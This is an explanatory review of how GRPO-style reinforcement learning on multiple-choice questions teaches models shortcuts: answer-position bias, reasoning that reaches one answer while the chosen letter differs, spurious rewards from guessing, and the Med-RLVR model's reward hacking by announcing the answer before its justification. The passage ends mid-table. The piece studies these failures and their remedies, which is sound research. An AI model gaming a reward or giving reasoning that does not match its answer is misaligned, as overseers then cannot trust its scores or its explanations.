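If a model solves 67% of four-option questions and A is the correct answer 40% of the time, choosing A instead of guessing at random on the rest raises its accuracy by 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.0495, or about 5 percentage points. If A is always correct, the gain is 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.2475, or about 25 points.

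| Share of questions solved | Gain when A is correct 40% of the time | Gain when A is always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 points | 60.0 points |
| 67% | 5.0 points | 24.8 points |
| 95% | 0.8 points | 3.8 points |

This suggests that models may be most likely to learn to exploit answer position on subjects they know least, because they have more unsolved questions there on which a better guess can earn a reward. Satisficing theory similarly predicts larger order effects among people who find the questions hard, but attributes them to people saving effort.

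The value of s should be measured only on questions that produce updates, which excludes those the model always gets right, whether or not the developers filter them out beforehand. A strong model may solve 95% of a dataset and still get most of its updates from the remaining 5%, where it guesses. Excluding the questions it solves could therefore remove much of the protection that its knowledge seems to provide.

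Models of similar strength may also differ in whether they learn to exploit the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checkers, concludes that a model's existing behavior determines whether it finds an error it can exploit. A weak model can't learn some exploits because it never produces the behavior that triggers the reward. That is little protection here, since any model that can answer the question can write the letter A. The review also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size, so the share of questions a model solves is unlikely to fully explain whether it learns an exploit.

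### How the habit locks in

Suppose the developers replace the skewed key with a uniform one when the model already chooses option A 99% of the time. The chance that all eight responses to a question are A is 0.99^8, or about 92%. Those groups produce no update, so the corrected key can affect the model only through the remaining 8% or so.

Fewer than 8% of groups produce an update, because a group can contain two different letters that are both wrong. The formula for mixed groups from Xia and colleagues gives the exact figures. If A is correct, each response is correct with probability 0.99, and about 92% of groups give no update. If another letter is correct and the model divides its few other choices evenly, that probability is 1/300, and about 97% of groups give no update. When the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, the average is 96%.

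In about half of the other 4% of groups, A is correct, so the update penalizes the stray response and strengthens the habit of choosing A. In the other half, the stray response is correct and the update weakens the habit. If it is the only stray response in its group, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of the seven A responses gets −0.38. If the model is guessing blindly, these two effects almost exactly cancel out. The model can recover only if its stray answers are right more often than chance, which may well happen if it mostly departs from A when it has a good reason to.

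*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while the updates accomplish nothing. A developer could therefore mistake a stuck model for one that has finished learning.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that the reward does not directly reinforce correct answers the model never samples, even in the full version of GRPO. The probabilities of those answers change only because all probabilities must sum to one, and through the KL term, if there is one. The KL term can help reduce position bias if the reference model lacks it, but will preserve the bias if the developers use the biased model as the new reference.

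Lock-in isn't absolute. With 16 responses per question, about 15% of groups contain a letter other than A, nearly twice as many as with eight. Developers can also replace uninformative groups with new ones, a method called dynamic sampling, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) credits to the earlier DAPO algorithm. But if only 4% of groups are informative, the model would have to answer about 25 questions to find one. All these figures assume that the option-A rate is 0.99 on every question. If it varies around that average, even fewer groups will contain another letter.

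### Habits that random rewards can strengthen

When correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model that guesses blindly has the same chance of a reward whichever letter it picks. Researchers have studied a more extreme case by training models on mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to the answers.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run, each response had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contained. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points when the model was rewarded for correct answers, and by 24.1 when it was rewarded for particular wrong answers.

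The random rewards seem to have worked by strengthening the model's habit of writing Python code, which happened to be useful. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, although it couldn't run it. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues traced this to clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of responses. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, since the start of the batch, responses with positive advantages stop raising it. This limit affects rare choices more than common ones. If the letter A has a probability of 0.85, the limit never applies, because a 20% rise would take it past 1. If B has a probability of 0.05, it can rise only to about 0.06 before the limit applies.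 Random rewards raise and lower the probabilities of both letters, but clipping limits more of the increases for B.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing clipping. They switched it off in the code, used larger batches for each update, or sampled fewer responses at a time. The last two methods left only one update per batch, so probabilities could not reach the limit. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code, but these runs were unstable and some improved by chance.

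The simplest demonstration is closer to multiple choice. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, and gave both options the same average reward. The program developed no systematic preference under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, but under GRPO it drifted toward whichever option had been more likely at the start. A model that guesses blindly with a slight preference for one letter would face the same situation on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

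Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely left its performance flat, as theory predicts. GRPO improved its performance with one random seed and worsened it with another. So the drift can be large without improving the model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the accuracy gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they trained the same model and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They think random rewards do less harm to models that already answer most of the training questions correctly. A stronger Llama model, trained on a reasoning model's responses, also improved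 with random rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead gives contamination as the cause, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The review describes the question as still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

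This dispute is mainly about why accuracy rose, so it matters less for letter preferences. Contamination can't explain the drift in a bandit that has no test problems to memorize. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping concentrates a model's responses on fewer possibilities. In their experiments with random rewards, the variety of responses steadily fell with clipping and rose without it. Under their theory, a choice between two options trained without clipping should become more lopsided on average if each option's probability starts between about 18% and 82%, and more even otherwise.

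*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on rising probabilities reduces variety, while the matching limit on falling probabilities increases it. Changing only one of these limits could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect.

Clipping might amplify a preference for A, as it seems to have amplified the use of Python. The bandit makes this plausible, but it is an inference, because none of these language-model experiments tracked option letters. A preference for A would also be harder to notice than the use of Python, because when correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that guesses blindly scores 25% whichever letter it prefers.

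The effect of random rewards also depends heavily on the model family. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and other uninformative rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Most of these models never wrote code. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was correct only 21% of the time when it did and 40% when it didn't, so amplifying that habit would have been harmful. If letter preferences behave the same way, the same balanced dataset could strengthen a preference for A in one model and for B in another, and leave a third unchanged.

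### Where skewed keys come from

Some answer keys are skewed because human test writers favor middle positions, and others because the files always store the correct option first. Shuffling the options fixes both problems, and *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) shuffled GPQA's options when building its test set.

Questions written by language models are a growing source of skewed answer keys, and asking the model to randomize the answer positions doesn't reliably fix this. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to write 1,000 medical questions each and to place the correct answer randomly and evenly among A, B, C and D. All six answer keys were far from uniform. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while its GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

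These skews are larger than the one in the 40% example. A model that guesses evenly on the GPT-OSS-120B questions would get a push of +0.074 toward C, about twice the earlier figure. If it solved 67% of the questions and always guessed C on the rest, it would score almost 10 percentage points higher than if it guessed evenly. None of the six models is among the strongest available in late 2026, but developers may still be using datasets that such models wrote.

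*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* obtained better results from a similar instruction. Without it, all ten language models produced skewed answer keys for questions about school subjects. Balancing the key would have required moving about 12% of the correct answers for Mistral-7B and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which, like other Gemini models, favored B and C. When the prompt asked for a roughly balanced set, the skew generally shrank. It almost disappeared for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about news articles, while smaller models still struggled.

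The most likely reason for the difference is that these models wrote many questions in one response, so they could see where they had put the earlier answers and compensate. Zhao and colleagues requested each question separately, so their models couldn't do this. They found the same contrast with random numbers. Models did somewhat better when they produced 1,000 numbers in one response than one number in each of 1,000 responses.

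The position of the correct answer also seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* trained small classifiers on models' internal activity as the models wrote the question. The classifiers predicted the correct answer's position better than chance. Altering that activity in a small Llama model moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with about 8 to 10% for random alterations of the same size. Some of the alterations also changed the question.

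Training can make models better at randomizing. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from specified probability distributions. The skill carried over only partly to the placement of correct answers, and some models became worse at arithmetic. A developer who only needs correct answers spread evenly across positions can have an ordinary program shuffle the options afterward, without retraining the model.

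## Training with the correct answer always at A

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a correct-answer reward can teach a position. They took word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and gave each problem four answer options. They then used 1,266 of these questions to build two training sets that differed only in the position of the correct answer. It was always option A in the biased set and varied in the unbiased set. Every label in both sets was correct, so checking the questions one by one would have turned up no errors.

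The researchers used GRPO to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, repeating the training with three random seeds. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. In the first of three training stages, the model answered with just a letter and no reasoning. The final test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions, so a model that always chose A would get about a quarter of them right.

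### Down to chance

Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models, fell from about 67% accuracy to 26% after biased training and chose A about 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected.

These losses are larger than they would be if the models had only learned to guess A on questions they couldn't solve. On a test with random answer positions, guessing A is as good as guessing any other letter, so Qwen2.5-1.5B would have stayed at about 67% if it had done only this. It must therefore have started choosing A on many questions that it had been able to solve.

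Choosing A was always correct in training, so the reward never penalized it. The model's probability of choosing A could therefore keep rising on every question until its reasoning no longer affected its choice.

It is harder to explain why the larger Qwen models resisted. High starting accuracy could be part of the reason, because if they already solved nearly all the training questions, most of their groups of responses would have been all correct and produced no update. But starting accuracy alone doesn't predict which models will resist. Llama 3.1-8B began at 82%, well above Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lost 51 points, compared with about 41 for the Qwen model. Its final score of 31% is what a model would score if it chose A regardless of content on about nine questions in ten and answered the others as well as before. Three or four model families are too few to show what does predict resistance.

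### Right arithmetic, wrong letter

One test question is about three juice boxes. Box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than box A, and box C costs $7 more than box A. How much more does box C cost than box B? The options are (A) 3, (B) 4, (C) 1 and (D) 2.

After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that B costs $9 and C costs $11, a difference of $2, but then chose option A, which is 3. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, where the written reasoning reaches the correct answer but the selected option is wrong. *CLARity* (2025) has a similar category of mismatch, the "dissociated answer", in which the reasoning reaches one option and the output gives another.

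The juice-box reasoning contains no mention that A is usually correct, and someone who read only the arithmetic would expect the answer D. Models often do mention a shortcut when it comes from the prompt. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of 12 reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither place in only 11.8%. A habit learned in training may be harder to catch by reading the reasoning, since the prompt contains nothing for the model to mention.

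Mishra and colleagues measured decoupling in two ways. A program extracted the numeric answer from the reasoning and compared it with the correct value, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the reasoning had reached the correct answer. For the biased Qwen2.5-3B, the decoupling rate was 0.19 by the numeric check and 0.66 by the judge.

The likely explanation for the lost accuracy depends on which figure is closer to the truth. If the judge is right, the model could still do most of the arithmetic but ignored the result. If the numeric check is closer, training may also have damaged the reasoning, or at least made the model less likely to finish it.

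The numeric check probably misses real cases, such as a response that spells out its result in words or ends with some other number. The judge may overcount, because it can solve a grade-school problem itself and may credit a response with a conclusion that the response only approached. The true rate is therefore probably between 0.19 and 0.66, and people would have to read a sample of the responses to narrow it down. Even a rate of 0.19 is enough to show that decoupling happens.

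### Mismatches that nobody planted

A model's reasoning and final answer can also fail to match after ordinary training. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images and videos. One video model trained with GRPO gave correct reasoning but a wrong answer in 18.4% of its responses, and flawed reasoning but a correct answer in only 2.5%.

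After GRPO, the share of a model's responses whose answer matched the reasoning fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on a video test and from 85.2% to 81.3% on a mathematics test, according to a judge model. Human experts who read 50 responses from each test also found declines, from 86% to 82% and from 88% to 82%. Those are differences of only two and three responses, so the human check supports the direction of the change but gives little information about its size.

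GRPO did not make this model more dependent on option order. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the options and had the model answer again from the same reasoning, it gave the same answer 49.8% of the time on the video test, up from 31.4% before GRPO. Both figures are low. The researchers noticed that the reasoning often ended by naming a letter, which points to the wrong option after a shuffle. The model seems to have picked up this habit in earlier supervised training, when it learned to imitate written examples.

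Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found a larger increase in mismatches when they trained a model on image questions with a reward for correct answers only. The share of responses whose reasoning did not support the final answer rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open-ended ones. These figures include responses with correct answers, so they cover more than decoupling. Open-ended questions have no letters or positions, so an answer-position habit cannot fully explain the increase.

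The training data also mattered. When Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on ordinary GSM8K questions, which have no options, mismatches on the image tests fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Mishra and colleagues also took their questions from GSM8K, so this result makes it less likely that GRPO or the arithmetic problems themselves caused the decoupling in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. However, Jia and colleagues used a different kind of model and a different test.

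Judge models can make the problem look worse than it is. Jia and colleagues reviewed their judge's decisions and found that it sometimes treated an early, provisional answer as the conclusion and missed a brief correction later. It also made mistakes when the options were pictures, because it was given only the letters.

### Other questions and a second round of training

The tendency to choose A extended beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects and wasn't the source of any training questions. Several of the biased models chose A unusually often.

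They also asked the models to help someone choose between two careers: (A) earning money by killing people and (B) earning money through honest work. They sampled each model's answer 50 times, then swapped the options and sampled 50 more. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chose killing when it was A | Chose killing when it was B |
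|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% (1–14%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| After unbiased training | 4% (1–14%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| After biased training | 84% (71–92%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| After biased, then unbiased training | 70% (56–81%) | 0% (0–7%) |

The 0% in the last column rules out the possibility that training on arithmetic made the model endorse murder, because a model that preferred that answer would have chosen it in either position. Without the swap, the 84% would look like evidence of such an endorsement. In one response the model chose killing and then warned that it was dangerous and "morally reprehensible".

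But a harmful answer is still harmful to anyone who acts on it, even if the model chose it for a harmless reason. The effect was also mostly confined to this one model. Qwen2.5-3B went from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. The confidence intervals cover only uncertainty about this one prompt, and another ethics question could give quite different results.

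Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on the unbiased set. Accuracy on mathematics recovered, but unevenly across models. When a model almost always chooses A, GRPO has few groups containing both correct and incorrect answers to learn from, which can slow or stop recovery. Recovery on other subjects was weaker. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions in two of its three runs, and Llama 3.2-3B did so on 76% and 72% in two of its runs. The sample of fifty questions is small, but large enough to distinguish these rates from the roughly 25% expected of a model with no preference.

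On the career question, the drop from 84% to 70% is small enough to be chance, so the extra training may have had no effect there. A developer who checked only the mathematics score could conclude that a model was repaired when it still favored A on other subjects. The extra training may have taught the model to use its reasoning again on arithmetic without removing its general preference for A. Testing this explanation would require a second round of training on mixed subjects.

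### What changes when A is only usually correct

These results come from the most extreme answer key possible. The simplified model of a partly informed guesser suggests how much this matters. Suppose that knowledge multiplies the weight of the correct option by κ on every four-option question. The preference for A then grows without limit if the share of correct answers at A, P_A, is greater than

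κ² / (κ² + 3)

An unbiased model with 67% accuracy has a κ of about 6.1, which puts the threshold at about 93%. At 82% accuracy, κ is about 13.7 and the threshold is about 98%. Below the threshold, the preference settles at a balance point. The next table shows where a model that starts at 67% accuracy would end up after enough training.

| Correct answers at A in training | Option-A rate on a test with even positions | Accuracy on that test |
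|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% | 66% |
| 60% | 45% | 61% |
| 80% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% | 25% |

Most of the loss occurs when nearly all the correct answers have the same letter. If 54.6% of them did, as in the medical questions that GPT-OSS-120B wrote, and the rest were spread evenly, this model would lose only about four points. Real models know some questions much better than others and may learn more during training, so these figures are only rough estimates.

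Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another kind of shortcut in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, which called for web search, and mathematics problems, which called for running code. They added an irrelevant instruction about answer format to the factual questions. After training, adding the same instruction to hard mathematics problems made the model about 22 percentage points more likely to search the web.

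Yang and colleagues then weakened the link by also attaching the instruction to some of the mathematics problems. When 90% or 80% of the questions with the instruction were factual, the effect was still about 12 points. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was no more than about 2 points. Each figure comes from a single run of 30 training steps, so a weaker link might still have an effect over longer training. The shortcut was also a choice of tool, which may be harder to learn than a letter. Any model can write A, but in their experiments the model learned a shortcut only for the tool it was learning to use well.

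A few exceptions in training can sometimes prevent a shortcut. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier video-game study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In one game, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right, and it usually ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

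The first training stage is another reason for caution. A small model that has to answer a word problem with a single letter can't write out the arithmetic, so it probably guesses much more often, and always choosing A raises the reward most for a model that guesses. The model may already have learned to choose A before it was allowed to reason, and the later stages probably did little to change this because every response ending in A was correct.

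The unbiased models also went through the letter-only stage, so this stage alone can't explain the difference between the two sets. But because every run included it, the experiment can't show whether a model that reasoned from the start would learn the habit as quickly, or at all. This is a serious gap, because developers who train models to reason usually ask for reasoning before the answer.

The source file of GPQA Diamond always lists the correct answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people shown GPQA questions in the file's original order chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice tests. Because the first option was always correct on GPQA, 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy. The paper interprets the higher rate as a possible position bias, but some knowledge of science would explain it just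 as well.

A test that also puts the correct answer always at A could hide this bias. According to *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), some open-source evaluation programs do this by default. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B would score close to 100% on such a test.

### Earlier evidence that position is easy to learn

Researchers found position habits in language models before RLVR existed. Those models learned from labelled examples (supervised learning) and answered questions by marking a phrase in a passage.

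Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained several such models on SQuAD, a large reading-comprehension dataset, using only the 28,263 training questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. Google's BERT then had an F1 score of 37.5 on the full test, compared with 85.1 when it trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. F1 measures how much the words of the phrase the model marks overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else.

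Ko and colleagues undid most of this without adding any examples in which the answer came later. During training, they combined the model's predictions with those of a fixed second predictor that always favored the first sentence. The model no longer gained anything by learning the position, so it had to learn other ways to find the answer. When they removed the second predictor for the test, BERT scored 81.6. The biased data had therefore contained enough information to learn the task, but under ordinary training the model had learned to rely on position because that was easier.

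In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared answer position with two other shortcuts. A model could answer their training questions by looking in the first sentence, finding the sentence most similar to the question, or finding the right type of phrase, such as a date for a "when" question. The researchers then tested the models on questions where only one of these methods worked. The models did best on the questions where position worked, and improved rapidly on them during the first few hundred training steps. They also partly learned the other two methods.

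Position was the easiest of these three shortcuts, but it may not be the easiest in multiple-choice questions. Shinoda and colleagues tested only word cues there, such as a word that appears more often in correct options.

They also varied how often the position shortcut failed. When about 70% of the training answers were outside the first sentence, BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it didn't. This is close to SQuAD's natural mix of about 68%. The shortcut had to fail more than half the time to balance the dataset in this way, because a passage has many sentences where the answer could be.

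### When a strong shortcut helps

Unlike the experiments above, Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a more skewed dataset helped models learn the real rule. They trained very small networks, with the same basic design as language models, to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to look only at the first number. When the shortcut gave the right answer in 50% of the training examples, which is no better than guessing, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the real rule. When it was right in 90% of them, 23 of the 30 learned it, meaning that at some point they correctly answered all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut failed.

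Chou and Hoang think the networks first learn the shortcut so well that the examples it solves no longer affect training. The remaining 10% would then dominate the updates and push the networks toward the real rule. In a related task, where the shortcut was to look at the largest number, the examples that the shortcut got wrong had a much stronger influence on training than the others. They did not intervene to test whether this stronger influence caused the improvement.

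One-layer networks rarely benefited, and most kept using the shortcut. With a different training setting, 21 of 30 two-layer networks learned the real rule in the largest-number task, but 15 of them later lost it. In an easier version of that task, the two-layer networks also learned the rule from balanced data, so balance isn't generally harmful.

The models that Mishra and colleagues trained could not escape the shortcut this way, because their biased set contained no exceptions. Even with exceptions, this may not work well under GRPO. In supervised learning, a confident wrong answer produces a large correction. But if a GRPO model confidently answers A eight times on a question where the answer is C, all eight responses get the same reward, so the exception has no effect.

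## Option counts, weak wrong answers and open-ended rewriting

Shuffling the options would have removed the shortcut from Mishra and colleagues' biased training set. But a model can earn rewards without sound reasoning even when correct answers are spread evenly across positions. It can guess, or reject the options that look wrong without working out which one is right. How often this succeeds depends on the number of options and how plausible the wrong ones are.

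### How often unsound reasoning earns a reward

The number of spurious rewards depends on how often unsound reasoning ends in the correct option. Guo and colleagues write this chance as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the share of these attempts on which the model guesses at random. On the rest, the model picks an option using something other than sound reasoning, and s is the chance that this option is correct. If the distractors are weak, s is high. For example, a model that reasons incorrectly about a medical case may still rule out three of the four treatments because they make no sense for any patient.

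Suppose the model guesses on half of these attempts, so λ = 0.5, and that s is 0.6 with weak distractors and 0.2 with strong ones. The formula then gives these chances of a reward after unsound reasoning:

| Distractors | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = 0.6) | 55% | 35% |
| Strong (s = 0.2) | 35% | 15% |

In this example, replacing one weak distractor with a strong one helps as much as adding eight more weak ones. If the model reasons unsoundly on 60% of its attempts, 33% of all attempts receive spurious rewards in the worst case and 9% in the best.

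λ and s are hard to measure separately, because you usually can't tell from a response with bad reasoning whether the model guessed. They also depend on n, since each added distractor might be a tempting one. But Guo and colleagues measured the overall rate of spurious rewards by having a language model judge the reasoning in sampled responses and then having people check its verdicts. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten.

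### Training on one number of options and testing on another

The formula suggests that developers should train on as many options as possible. Guo and colleagues tested this with 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, holding out 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives accuracy (%) on the two-option and ten-option versions of the test.

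| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

On both tests, each model did best after training on the same number of options as the test used. Training on two options instead of ten lowered Llama's score on the ten-option test by about 6 points and Qwen2's by about 3. Training on ten instead of two lowered their scores on the two-option test by about 3 and 9 points, respectively. Guo and colleagues put the scores from all five tests on a common scale and concluded that too many training options are generally better than too few, depending on the model. Qwen2's 9-point loss suggests that the choice of model does matter. With 1,413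 test questions, differences of a point or two may be due to chance, so the order of the middle rows means little.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. Two-option training raised its accuracy from 81.9% to 86.1% on two-option questions, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% on ten-option questions. Ten-option training raised both scores, to 83.8% and 67.9%.

Part of the cause may be a letter preference. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers of the ten-option test evenly from A to J and recorded which letters the models chose. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even, and the untrained models were in between. In two-option training, the correct answers were split evenly between A and B but were never at C or beyond, which is a heavy skew when the test runs from A to J. The models had not learned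 to favor the last option, or they would have chosen J too often. But A and B were also the first two positions on the list, so the preference could be for the letters or the positions.

Models trained on ten options also did worse on two-option questions, even though they chose their letters almost evenly, so a preference for A and B can't explain these losses. Guo and colleagues think the models adapt to the number of choices itself. Comparing two candidates closely may be a different skill from searching through ten.

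Developers who know how many options the model will face can match that number by deleting distractors or writing more. When Guo and colleagues cut questions to two options and had each model write eight new distractors, accuracy on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1% for Llama and from 46.7% to 50.7% for Qwen2. Llama remained below the 58.6% it reached with the original ten options, but Qwen2 matched its original result. Distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, were no more useful than the models' own. Developers who don't know the format in advance can train on an equal mix of all five versions, which gave average scores within half a point of the best single version.

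### Weak and strong distractors

Guo and colleagues then kept the number of options at two and varied the strength of the distractor. They had a model answer each ten-option question eight times and measured each distractor's strength by its share of the model's wrong answers. For each question, they kept the strongest distractor, the weakest or a random one. When each model rated the distractors for its own training, its accuracy on the ten-option test after training was as follows.

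| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors clearly did harm, but the strongest ones beat random ones by less than a point, which could be chance. A distractor's strength also depends on which model is answering. When the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the strongest distractors, both models did slightly worse than with random ones, presumably because DeepSeek-V3.1 makes different mistakes than they do.

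Weak distractors are harmful apparently because the questions rewarded quick elimination for a while and then stopped producing updates. In the training records, the models soon answered many of the questions correctly in all eight attempts, and their responses became shorter.

Guo and colleagues developed a procedure for strengthening distractors called iterative distractor curation. The model to be trained first answers each question several times, and the program discards any distractor the model never chooses. Another model writes replacements, and the program keeps those that the first model chooses at least once. When every slot is full, the program tries to replace the weakest remaining distractor with a stronger one. The seven rounds take about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

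They applied this to MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and tested the trained models on it and four other medical tests. Compared with the untrained models, average accuracy rose by 3.23 points for Qwen2 and 3.27 for Llama. Compared with ordinary RLVR on the original questions, the gains were 1.73 and 2.45 points. Curation also reduced spurious rewards from 26.0% to 11.0%.

The evidence that these gains are stable is weaker than it appears. Guo and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the curated runs agreed closely. But the averages for ordinary RLVR in these repeated runs, 39.33% and 48.59%, are closer to those of the untrained models in the main results (39.39% and 48.63%) than to those of the trained models (40.89% and 49.45%). A separate experiment on law questions found a gain of 2.7 points over ordinary RLVR, but the test set had about 100 questions,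 so the gain is roughly three questions.

Curation can accidentally add a second correct answer. The model would choose it very often, so the procedure would rate it as an excellent distractor. Guo and colleagues therefore used a language model to reject any new distractor with the same meaning as the correct answer. In 35,000 rounds of writing distractors for 5,000 questions, this check caught 652, including "thiamine" where the correct answer was vitamin B1. But it tests only for identical meaning, so if two different drugs were both reasonable treatments, the second could pass, and training would then penalize the model for choosing it.

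### Answers that come before the reasoning

More plausible wrong answers make it harder to reach the correct letter by elimination, but they don't require the model to reason first. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 medical questions with more than four options each. The model had to write its reasoning in a marked block and then give a letter. It received a reward of 1 for a correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format.

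The model first learned the format and wrote fairly long discussions of the options, then more concise ones. Later it began its reasoning with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and then added a short justification. Because a language model writes from left to right, that justification could not have influenced the choice of letter. When Zhang and colleagues penalized this, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. Penalizing wrong answers made the behavior more common and slightly lowered accuracy.

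The model then started to put step-by-step reasoning before the marked block. It eventually returned to reasoning inside the block, though it still revealed some answers early. Zhang and colleagues saw similar patterns in a 7B model. They suggest that the multiple-choice format is responsible, because the prompt already contains every possible answer. A model can name C at once and have a fair chance of being right, but it can rarely guess the result of a long calculation.

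Zhang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but the model still improved. It did about as well on MedQA as a model trained on labelled examples, and about 8 points better on the health questions in MMLU-Pro. The comparison model answered without any reasoning, so the result suggests that RLVR taught something more transferable, but it doesn't show how much of the written reasoning was sound. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the stages with sample responses and did not report how often the model answered first.

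### Discounting lucky answers

Another approach leaves the questions unchanged and gives less weight to rewards that probably came from luck. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) calls a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is higher than 1/n, the rate for random guessing among n options. The true rate is unknown, but the model's sampled responses give an estimate.

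Schumann and Riezler begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If k of G responses are correct, the updated distribution for the true success rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + G − k). The portion of this distribution above 1/n is the probability that the question is solvable. They multiply each response's advantage by that probability. Their advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

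The effect is easiest to see with four options and eight responses:

| Correct responses | Usual advantage of a correct response | Probability that the question is solvable | Adjusted advantage |
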